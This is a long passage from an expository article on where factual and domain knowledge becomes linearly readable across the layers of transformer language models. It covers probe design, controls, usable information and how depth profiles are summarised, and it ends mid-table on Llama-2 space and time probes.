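# Where factual and domain knowledge becomes linearly accessible across the layers of transformer language models

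## How a transformer handles a factual question, layer by layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It represents the text as a sequence of vectors, which a stack of similar processing blocks, called layers, revises in turn. The network then converts the final vectors into a probability for every possible next piece. Models have from about 12 layers to over 100. They answer many factual questions without looking anything up, so their weights, the numbers set by training, must contain information from which they can derive those answers.

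Researchers record the vectors between layers to find the depth at which a fact, or the facts of a field such as medicine or law, become readable. They usually train a linear probe for each layer, which is a small classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, and plot its accuracy against depth. They disagree about what the resulting curve shows, largely because they use the same words ("the model has the fact at layer 20") for several different claims.

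### One prompt, from tokens to answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, recall facts. Both models are decoder-only, the design behind most chatbots, and process text from left to right. One example from the paper is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". This fact has a subject ("Beats Music"), a relation ("is owned by") and an object ("Apple").

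The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in these two models. Common words mostly stay whole, but rarer names split into pieces, so Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Answers can be split too, so an experiment that scores only the next token may score just "Wash" when the answer is "Washington".

A lookup table then gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this vector has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 16,384 in the largest. At this point, apart from any signal for word order, "Music" has the same vector whether the text is about Beats Music or sheet music.

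Each layer now changes the vectors in two ways. Its attention part moves information between token positions, and its MLP part (a small network of its own) transforms each position separately. For the token at position i, layer l does this:

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here h is the hidden state, also called an activation, a is the output of attention and m is the output of the MLP. The formula leaves out normalisation and bias terms. The sum has the same form in GPT-2 and GPT-J, although the MLP in GPT-2 takes the hidden state after attention's output has been added, while GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel on h_i(l−1).

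In a decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "Music" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in". If a probe finds information about Apple there, the model computed it about the subject without using the rest of the question. Only the hidden state at "by" can reflect the whole question, and the model has to produce "Apple" from that state.

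Each layer also adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the hidden state after layer l is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to l have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. A contribution persists unless a later layer subtracts it, and they saw hints that certain MLP neurons and attention heads do this. They also point out that rotating the whole space, with matching changes to the weights, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single coordinate of the vector therefore has a privileged meaning, which is a good reason for probes to look for directions across many coordinates.

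After the last layer L, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix W with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives each token a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become probabilities:

p = softmax(W h_N(L))

where N is the last position. If recall succeeds, "Apple" gets the highest one.

Geva and colleagues traced this prompt through both models with a gradient-based measure that estimates how much each position's hidden state contributes to the score for "Apple". The position of "owned" mattered only in the first few layers. The subject's positions stayed relevant until deep in the network, and by the last layer nearly all the relevance was at the final position. Across their dataset, the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the layers. Gradients give only a first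 approximation of what a computation depends on, but the same group's experiments blocking attention between positions gave results consistent with this pattern.

Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces it with hyper-connections, in which the model carries several residual streams in parallel and mixes them with a matrix before adding each new output. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the input to a layer is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights that the model computes separately for every token. In such models, no single vector is obviously "the hidden state after layer 30", and an early contribution can fade because later layers give it little weight, without any layer subtracting it. This may do little damage to probing in DeepSeek's case, because the rows and columns of its mixing matrix each sum to one. The total across the parallel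 streams therefore still grows by simple addition and would be a natural thing to probe.

### Recording hidden states and comparing models

Running the model involves calculating every hidden state, so anyone with the weights can save copies without affecting the run. A ten-token question in the largest Llama 3 model yields 1,260 vectors, one for each position after each of 126 layers. In a standard transformer, these vectors all have the same length, so a researcher can fit the same kind of probe at every layer and compare the scores. The researcher must also choose which position to probe. Geva and colleagues read the subject at its last token because it is the only token in the name that can attend to the whole name. Companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights do not give outsiders its hidden states, so most published work is on open-weight models.

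Layer numbers are not directly comparable across models because models differ in depth. The three models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* have 32, 80 and 126 layers. Larger models do not always have more layers. The larger *DeepSeek-V4* model has more than twenty times as many parameters as the 80-layer Llama model but fewer layers. Researchers therefore usually plot results against relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

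| Model | Parameters | Layers | Relative depth of layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 0.42 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 0.33 |

Geva and colleagues took their examples of hidden states rich in information about a subject from layer 40 of GPT-2 XL and layer 22 of GPT-J, which are at similar relative depths (0.83 and 0.79). Such depths are comparable only if the sources count layers the same way. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* counts the attention part and the MLP part (a mixture of experts in this model) as separate layers when it describes its weighted sums, so eight of its layers make four standard transformer blocks.

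### Where layer-by-layer probing came from

Linear probing began with image-recognition networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of several such networks. The probes' error fell almost continuously with depth. In ResNet-50, it dropped from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so it cannot add information about the picture. Alain and Bengio attributed the falling error to a change in the form of the information. For example, a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code both contain the lion, but a person can quickly recognize it only in the photograph.

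This point matters more for facts than it did for the lion example. The tokens "Beats Music" already identify one company, so a decoder with a large enough lookup table could return "Apple" from the embeddings alone. The layer at which a fact becomes decodable is therefore meaningful only if a study limits the decoder's power, usually by using a linear probe.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied the approach to BERT, a 2018 Google model that takes in a whole sentence at once. Older language software ran a fixed series of programs that, in order, labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and decided which expressions refer to the same thing. The paper found these kinds of information concentrated at successive depths in BERT, in the same order. Each kind appeared at a similar relative position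 in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions, which was an early argument for using relative depth. The paper cautioned that detecting a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, built a probe that accounted for token position, training rounds and random seeds as well as layer depth. They found regularities stronger than the one across layers, and doubted that depth was the best way to explain BERT.

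Most of this work concerned one family of models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), also circulated as *Echoes of BERT*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. It covered much less of the pipeline than its second title suggests, testing only a word's lexeme (that "walked" is a form of "walk") and its inflection (that "walked" is past tense). It did not test parsing, semantic roles or coreference, so it doesn't show whether modern models repeat BERT's order.

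Li and Subramani's results complicate the picture of a steady rise in accuracy across layers. In English, their linear probes identified inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth, so there is no layer at which it "appears". Accuracy for lexemes was high in early layers and lower in later ones, and in Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Even the high early scores may be misleading, because probes trained on random labels did about as well, which suggests that the lexeme probes were mostly memorising words.

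Their measurements also show that relative depth is only a rough way to compare models, because the middle layers of one model need not resemble those of another. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the middle layers collapse, meaning that a handful of directions account for nearly all the variation among hidden states. Llama and Gemma compress gradually. The largest activations in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

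### Recognising a field and knowing its facts

Tense and parts of speech are properties of the text, but a fact such as Apple's ownership of Beats Music is not in the prompt. Probes for facts are also harder to interpret than probes for tense, because a hidden state can encode the topic of a text without encoding any particular fact about it. For example, a probe can label both "Warfarin thins the blood" and "Warfarin thickens the blood" as medicine just by recognising the field. Telling the two statements apart requires domain knowledge, meaning the facts that belong to the field.

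Geva and colleagues give examples of how close domain knowledge and specific facts can be in a model. They split the MLP's output into components and looked at which vocabulary entries each one promoted. For "Beats Music", a dominant component in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL promoted "Technology", "Apple", "iPod", "cloud", "software" and "platform". For the Acura ILX, a compact car, one in layer 19 promoted "Highway", "truck", "automobile" and "traffic". Honda, which makes the car, was not among the top entries. The researchers picked these cases by hand and did not measure how typical they are. Still, a classifier trained to separate technology from motoring could do well on such vectors, and its success would not show whether they encode who owns or makes what.

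Even the "Apple" in the first list is ambiguous. It may be there because Apple owns Beats Music, or because Apple is often mentioned in text about technology. To tell which, one would have to test whether the hidden states for Beats Music are more strongly associated with "Apple" than those for technology companies that Apple does not own.

### Five claims about one fact

Someone who locates the ownership of Beats Music "at layer 20" could mean any of five things:

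- The fact is stored in the weights: they suffice to produce "Apple" from a prompt that does not contain it.
- The fact is present in the activations: some decoder, however elaborate, could recover "Apple" from the hidden state.
- The fact is linearly accessible at that layer: a linear probe predicts it on held-out examples, clearly better than control baselines allow.
- The fact is visible in the model's predictions at that layer: converting the hidden state into vocabulary probabilities puts "Apple" at or near the top.
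- The fact is used: changing or removing that information in the hidden state changes the answer.

Before analyzing layers, Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, about 1,200 for each model. Apart from lucky guesses, this selection establishes that the model stores the facts, but it doesn't show which weights store them. Their account also leaves out cases where a model has a fact but fails to produce it.

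An intervention tests whether a model uses a piece of information only if it measures the effect on the model's output. Li and Subramani pushed hidden states from one inflection towards another, for example from "-ed" to "-ing", and found the push less effective in the collapsed middle layers of some models, even though probe accuracy there stayed high. But they measured success by whether their own linear classifier changed its label, so the experiment did not test whether the model used the inflection information when writing.

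## What it means for a fact to be linearly accessible

Linear probes directly test only one of the five claims about a fact, that it is linearly accessible. The definition of linear accessibility includes held-out examples and control baselines because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the fact.

### The probe and its test

Suppose a researcher runs a model on many prompts and saves one hidden state h per prompt, always from the same layer, together with a label y. If the label has two values, such as true and false, the usual probe is logistic regression:

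p(y = 1) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the weight vector, b is a constant, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the correct labels in the training set get high probabilities. Labels with more than two possible values require one weight vector per value and a softmax in place of σ.

If the label is a number, such as a year of birth, the usual choice is ridge regression, which picks w and b to minimise

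Σ (y_i − w · h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used λ = 1 and predicted the logarithm of each number, so that an error of a factor of two is penalised equally for small and large numbers. Researchers more often tune λ. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which fitted ridge probes for place and time, tried at least twenty values and chose one by cross-validation within the training set.

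Logistic probes need a penalty too. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a hyperplane (the many-dimensional equivalent of a straight line) can often separate the two classes of hidden states almost perfectly. Once the separation is perfect, multiplying w and b by ten always lowers the training loss, so the weights would grow indefinitely without a penalty.

Researchers test a probe on examples that were not used in its training. For instance, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on 70% of their statements and tested them on the other 30%. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Many papers shorten AUROC to AUC. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

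For facts, a random split into training and test sets may not be strict enough. If differently worded sentences about Paris appear in both sets, a probe for the country can score well on the test set by memorising that vectors for "Paris" go with France. Keeping all the sentences about a subject in the same set prevents this.

### Four labels that papers call "knowledge"

Papers about knowledge in hidden states train their probes on at least four different labels:

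| Label | Example input | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| The object of the fact | "Beats Music is owned by" | Apple |
| The truth of a statement | "Beats Music is owned by Apple." | True |
| Whether the model knows the answer | "Who owns Beats Music?" | Known, if the model reliably answers "Apple" |
| The topic of the text | "Who owns Beats Music?" | Technology |

Only a probe that predicts a fact's object tests whether the hidden state contains the answer itself. Such a probe needs objects that recur, because it cannot predict "Apple" unless "Apple" was a label in training. Researchers therefore favour objects that many subjects share, such as countries, or numbers. For example, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) trains a ridge probe to predict birth years at each layer of Llama-2-7B.

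A true-or-false statement already contains a candidate answer, so the model only has to recognise a correct pairing, which it might do even for facts it could never produce unprompted. Whether the answer is known depends on the model, so the same question can have different labels for two models, and a probe for this label does not reveal the answer. Topic is the label least tied to any particular fact, as the two statements about warfarin showed. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes to sort 215 prompts into 16 categories of task and found that some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable at earlier layers than others.

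A probe can separate true statements from false ones at an early layer without tracking truth in general. Poulis and colleagues took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and probed the final token in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUROC was nearly perfect from layer 4, an eighth of the way through the model. But when they applied the same probes to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones.

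An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1. Suppose the early probes respond to whether the city and the country belong together. A matching pair makes a plain statement true and a negated one false, so these probes would have an AUROC of 1 on plain statements and 0 on negated ones. If so, the link between Paris and France is linearly accessible by layer 4, but the truth of the sentence, which also depends on the word "not", becomes accessible only later. Poulis and colleagues more cautiously suggest that early probes may capture surface features.

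Their analysis of the geometry fits a gradual change. They compared two directions in hidden-state space that separate true from false statements, one that reverses under negation and one that stays stable. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the stable one explained 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in deeper layers the stable one dominated. An earlier study by Bürger and colleagues had described both directions from layer 12 alone, where the two are about equal.

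The depth also depended on the kind of statement, so even one model has no single layer at which it represents truth. For statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, truth became readable late, and the probe reached only 0.82 even at layer 25. Prompt wording also mattered, because asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct made the truth directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

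### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

A rising depth profile looks like a record of the model gaining information about the fact. That cannot be literally right, for the following reasons:

1. As in Alain and Bengio's image networks, each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so nothing more about the prompt enters on the way.
2. Processing data cannot add information about anything. If X is the data, Y the label and t any function, then I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data processing inequality.
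3. The full set of hidden states after layer 20 therefore holds no more information about the owner of Beats Music than the set after layer 5, or than the tokens themselves.
4. Yet probes often predict facts better from layer 20 than from layer 5.

In Shannon's terms, the layers' weights add no information about the answer, because they are part of the function t and are the same for every prompt. Mutual information already assumes a reader who knows exactly how prompts and answers go together, and for that reader the tokens "Beats Music" are enough to determine the answer.

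Models don't seem to lose information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard decoder-only transformer, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. Random initialisation followed by gradient descent has zero probability of reaching the parameter settings where this fails. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike at any layer of any model they tested. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent, since anyone with an unlimited decoder could in principle recover the prompt from the hidden state and look up the answer.

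The way out is to measure information relative to a reader with limited abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by fixing a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after a reader sees h is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](y)

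Here f[h](y) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see h, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

If true and false are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always assigned the correct label a probability of 0.9, about 0.15 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the usable information would be about 0.85 bits. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information and the inequality holds again. For a linear family with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals the R² of a regression multiplied by the variance of the label. Ordinary probe scores therefore already measure usable information or are closely related to it.

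Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader can use the message only after it is decrypted. The same can happen with a linear probe. Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is whether they are equal. The coordinates determine the label, but no straight line separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, and the best logistic probe gives each label a probability of 1/2 on every input. Now suppose a layer multiplies the two coordinates and writes the product into a third. A linear probe can read the label from the third coordinate without error, so usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, even though the first two coordinates already determined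 the third.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied this idea to the layers of language models. Other researchers had argued from the data processing inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues replied that mutual information was the wrong target, because giving every sentence its own integer would preserve all the mutual information in BERT's hidden states, yet nobody would find the integers as useful. They also noted that choosing the family V amounts to a hypothesis about how the model encodes the label. A linear depth profile shows at which layers information takes a linear form, and a different family could give a different profile.

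Usable information can also fall. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its hidden state. Their accuracy was lowest around the middle of the network and partly recovered in later layers, so the middle layers cannot have discarded the token's identity.

#### What attention adds at one position

The third premise above is about the full set of hidden states, while a probe usually reads a single position. The information at a single position can increase, even in Shannon's sense. For example, the embedding of "by" holds no information about the company, but attention then brings some in from the positions of "Beats Music". Probe accuracy at the final position can therefore rise because attention has moved information there, as well as because information already there has changed form.

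Strictly speaking, however, delivery may finish very early. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the two closest were 0.001 apart after the first layer. The smallest distance grew to 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 at the end. In principle, then, one layer of attention was enough for the last-token state to identify each prompt. But such small differences are of little use to a linear probe, and later attention layers can still deliver the same information in a form the probe can read. To separate delivery from computation in practice, researchers compare profiles at different positions, since the last token of the subject does not require information from later words.

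### How probes mislead

Hidden states have thousands of coordinates and datasets are often small, which makes it easy to fit a probe to nothing. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how to count the ways in which a hyperplane through the origin can divide n points in d dimensions:

C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

The formula requires the points to be in general position, which roughly means that no more of them line up than chance would allow. If n is no larger than d, the sum is 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. Take 215 prompts, as in Bouwens's dataset, and hidden states with 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3 8B. There are about 5 × 10⁶⁴ ways to label the prompts with two values, and under this condition a linear probe can fit all of them perfectly, including labels assigned by coin toss. Real hidden states cluster and may break the condition, so it is safer to say that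 a probe can fit almost all of them. With 8,192 prompts, twice the number of dimensions, half of all labellings would still be linearly separable.

Accuracy on the training set is therefore useless as evidence here. Held-out accuracy is much better evidence, but 215 prompts in 16 categories leave only about 13 per category to split between training and testing. Bouwens reports that his ranking of layers is unstable as a result. When he used raw activations instead of standardised ones, the rank correlation with the original ordering was 0.287, and with another normalisation it was 0.101. He therefore makes claims only about broad early, middle and late phases.

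#### Control tasks and selectivity

A good held-out score can still mislead if the probe uses a shortcut that also works on the test set. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure one such shortcut, memorising words. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model made of recurrent networks, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right in the test set only by recognising the word and remembering its tag from training. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

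A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, and the difference between these scores gives a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two had almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

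The most important result for depth profiles is that accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's two main layers in opposite orders. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes there use this information. Two years later, Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing as another way to address the problem. It trains one probe on the word's embedding together with the hidden state and another on the embedding alone, then takes the difference in performance. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ordinary probing had suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embedding decays. The correction did not change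 the results for names and sentiment.

Selectivity relies on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* questioned in 2022. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hidden states encode which word they represent, so a high control score may be partly due to the hidden states rather than the probe.

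Probes for facts need different controls. Many studies shuffle the labels among the examples and train again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for geographic facts and, where the label was a number, reported 1 − (probe error / control error). A probe with half the error of its control would score 0.5. But if every fact appears only once, a probe cannot predict shuffled labels in the test set, however much it can memorise, so the control scores at chance by design. This control can still catch a leak between training and test data and show how high a score can get by luck, but it cannot reveal a shortcut, because shuffling breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels too.

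A better control shuffles the labels but leaves the suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would work in an intervention. States from early in a chain of reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and the real probes still beat these controls by 0.284 AUROC on average in Llama 3.1 8B. A similar control for domain knowledge would shuffle labels only within medicine and only within law, so that recognising the field could not explain the real probe's advantage.

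#### Nonlinear probes

If a small neural network predicts a label better than any linear probe, the model may hold some of the information in a nonlinear form, or the network may have memorised its training examples, as with ELMo. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, reduced the risk of memorising by using very large training sets (at least 643,000 examples per layer) and test questions that were new to the probe. They wanted to predict whether the model's answer was correct. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and the probe predicted whether that word described the answer correctly. Because each answer could appear with either word, features of the answer alone, such as its length, could not help the probe.

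In all three models, the neural network beat every linear probe at every layer tested, from layer 10 up. At the best layers, the network and linear probes had AUROCs of 0.759 and 0.711 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.687 and 0.610 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.732 and 0.632 in Qwen2.5-3B. The best layer also depended on the probe. In Qwen, it was layer 11 for the linear probe and layer 20 for the network.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal for correctness. Their labels make this hard to establish because the task is structured like the example with two coordinates. "True" after a correct answer and "False" after a wrong one both count as a match, so the label depends on whether the appended word agrees with the answer's correctness. A model could encode correctness along one straight line and the appended word along another, and a linear probe would still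 perform at chance until the model had compared the two. The network's advantage over linear probes might therefore arise because the model only partly carries out this comparison, even if correctness on its own is perfectly linear. The network also did not always score higher. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, the simplest linear probe for Qwen scored 0.672 and the network 0.573.

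### A controlled case: known and unknown facts

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, November 2026) has more controls than most studies. The researchers built a bank of 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with a question in Arabic and another in English. They asked a model every question eight times and labelled a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were correct. For the probing experiment, they labelled a fact as unknown only if all eight attempts failed. They left out the cases in between, which makes the task easier than sorting all the facts.

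For each of three models, they drew 5,000 examples with equal numbers of known and unknown facts in each language, so the language of a question could not predict whether the fact was known. They ran the model once per question and saved the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer, before the model generated any of its answer. They then trained a ridge classifier on these states using five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth and rotates until every example has been tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, each fold has about 4,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions. Cover's count implies that a linear probe could fit nearly any labelling of that many examples, so the evidence has to come from the held-out scores and the controls.

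| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak AUC | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.890 |
| Layer of the peak | 16 of 32 | 33 of 48 | 39 of 60 |
| Relative depth of the peak | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AUC at layer 0 (embeddings) | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| AUC with shuffled labels | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| AUC from question length alone | at most 0.58 | at most 0.58 | at most 0.58 |
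| AUC from popularity alone | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

In all three models the curve flattens out from the middle of the network onward, so the exact layer of the peak means little, and picking the best of 32 to 60 layers slightly inflates the peak score. The score is still far above what question length or popularity (measured by page views) could produce alone. When Aijaz and colleagues resampled the data for the largest model so that known and unknown questions had matching lengths, the AUC fell from 0.890 to 0.831. Length may have contributed a little, but most of the signal remained.

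The layer-0 control is weaker than it looks. The questions went through each model's chat template, which adds fixed markers after the user's text, so the last prompt token almost certainly has the same embedding for every question. A probe on identical vectors has to score 0.5 whatever the questions contain. The control therefore confirms that the signal reached the last position through the layers, but that signal could still be only the wording of the question, carried there by attention. A probe on the average embedding of all the question's tokens would have been a stronger baseline.

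The main gap in the controls is that they don't account for topic. The bank covers 13 domains, and models probably know more about some of them than others. Some kinds of question may also be easier to guess, such as those with only a few plausible answers. A probe that recognised the domain or the type of question would then beat chance without any signal about the individual fact. Shuffling labels within each domain, or conditional probing with the domain as the baseline, would measure how much of the 0.953 this explains. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, but the published controls don't rule that out.

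Even if the whole signal is specific to each fact, it may reflect only familiarity with the subject. A layer could encode that a certain poet appeared often in the training data, and a probe could use this to predict that the model will answer correctly, even if the poet's birthplace is not yet linearly accessible at that layer. Testing this would require a probe for the birthplace itself, and in a bank of obscure facts many of the answers may occur too rarely to train one.

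## Measuring the depth at which knowledge appears

Training a probe at every layer produces a curve of probe performance across layers, but papers usually report a single number, such as the layer where truth "emerges". Researchers use at least six rules to derive that number, and on the same curve these rules can give results that differ by half the depth of the network.

### Six summaries of one curve

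Suppose a model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and a probe for a true-or-false label has these held-out accuracies:

0.50, 0.52, 0.60, 0.78, 0.86, 0.88, 0.88, 0.84

Guessing gives 0.50. The numbers are invented, but many real curves also rise steeply, level off and dip slightly at the end.

Most of the rules need no formula. The exception is the centre of mass, an average of the layers' relative depths in which each layer i counts in proportion to how far its accuracy α_i lies above chance, c:

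centre of mass = Σ (i/d)(α_i − c) / Σ (α_i − c)

Here d is the number of layers. In the example, the accuracies above chance add up to 1.86. Multiplied by their layer numbers, they add up to 9.06, so the centre of mass is at layer 9.06 / 1.86 = 4.87.

| Summary | Rule | Layer | Relative depth | Relative depth at half the height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jump | First layer at least 10% more accurate than the one before | 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
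| Threshold crossing | First layer with an accuracy of 0.7 | 3 | 0.375 | never |
| Largest gain | Layer with the biggest rise over the one before | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Centre of mass | Average depth, weighted by accuracy above chance | 4.87 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Peak | Most accurate layer | 5 (tied with 6) | 0.625 (tied with 0.75) | 0.625 (tied with 0.75) |
| Converging point | Last layer whose accuracy is within 3% of the one before | 6 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

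One curve thus has five different depths, from 0.25 to 0.75. Relative depth also depends on the divisor: some papers use the index of the last layer, here 7, which would move the peak from 0.625 to 0.71.

The last column applies the same rules to a curve of the same shape but half the height above chance: 0.50, 0.51, 0.55, 0.64, 0.68, 0.69, 0.69, 0.67. Accuracy rises at the same layers as on the original curve, but the first jump and the converging point both move one layer deeper, and accuracy never reaches the threshold. This happens because all three rules have fixed cut-offs, and halving the height changes which layers meet them. Under such rules, a fact that is only harder to read can seem to appear at a deeper layer.

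The centre-of-mass rule gives a layer closer to the middle whenever a profile is broad. Li and Subramani's probes could decode inflection at every depth, so its centre of mass would lie near mid-network even though the information was accessible from the start. The first-jump rule can fail to identify any layer in a deep model, because accuracy can climb from 0.5 to 0.9 over 40 layers in steps of about 0.01 and never rise by 10% between adjacent layers.

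#### Gain over the previous layer

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, made the case for looking at gains. In the older language software with its fixed series of programs, they point out, a property belongs to the stage that adds it, however long later stages pass it on. They define the gain of layer i as

Acc(l_i) − Acc(l_(i−1))

and propose a variant in which the probe reads both layers together:

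Acc([l_i ; l_(i−1)]) − Acc(l_(i−1))

The variant prevents information that a layer loses from cancelling out information that it adds. A layer's share of the information that emerges in the network is its positive gain divided by the sum of all positive gains. In the invented curve, layer 3's share is 0.18 / 0.38, or 47%.

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested these measures on grammar, using small nonlinear probes and seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. In one test, they compared words used as their most frequent part of speech with words used as a rarer one. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy peaked at layer 3.6 for the frequent uses and layer 6.1 for the rarer ones. The largest gain came at layer 2.3 for the frequent uses and layer 1.3 for the rarer ones, which reverses the order. For both kinds of use, the first three layers supplied about three quarters of the total gain.

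The results varied considerably among the seven models. Gains are also noisier than accuracies because each is the difference between two estimates, and shares of the positive gains ignore losses at later layers. Still, where knowledge becomes readable is clearly a separate question from where it is most readable, and a paper that reports only the peak answers only the second.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

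Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) produced an early set of profiles for facts in large decoder-only models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of places, people, works and events through the Llama-2 and Pythia models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name after every layer. They used ridge probes on these activations to predict the object of a fact, either a place's latitude and longitude or the date associated with a name.

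The table gives the results for the largest Llama-2 model at 60% depth. R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the probe accounts for on test data. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Names | Number | Value to predict | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.911 |
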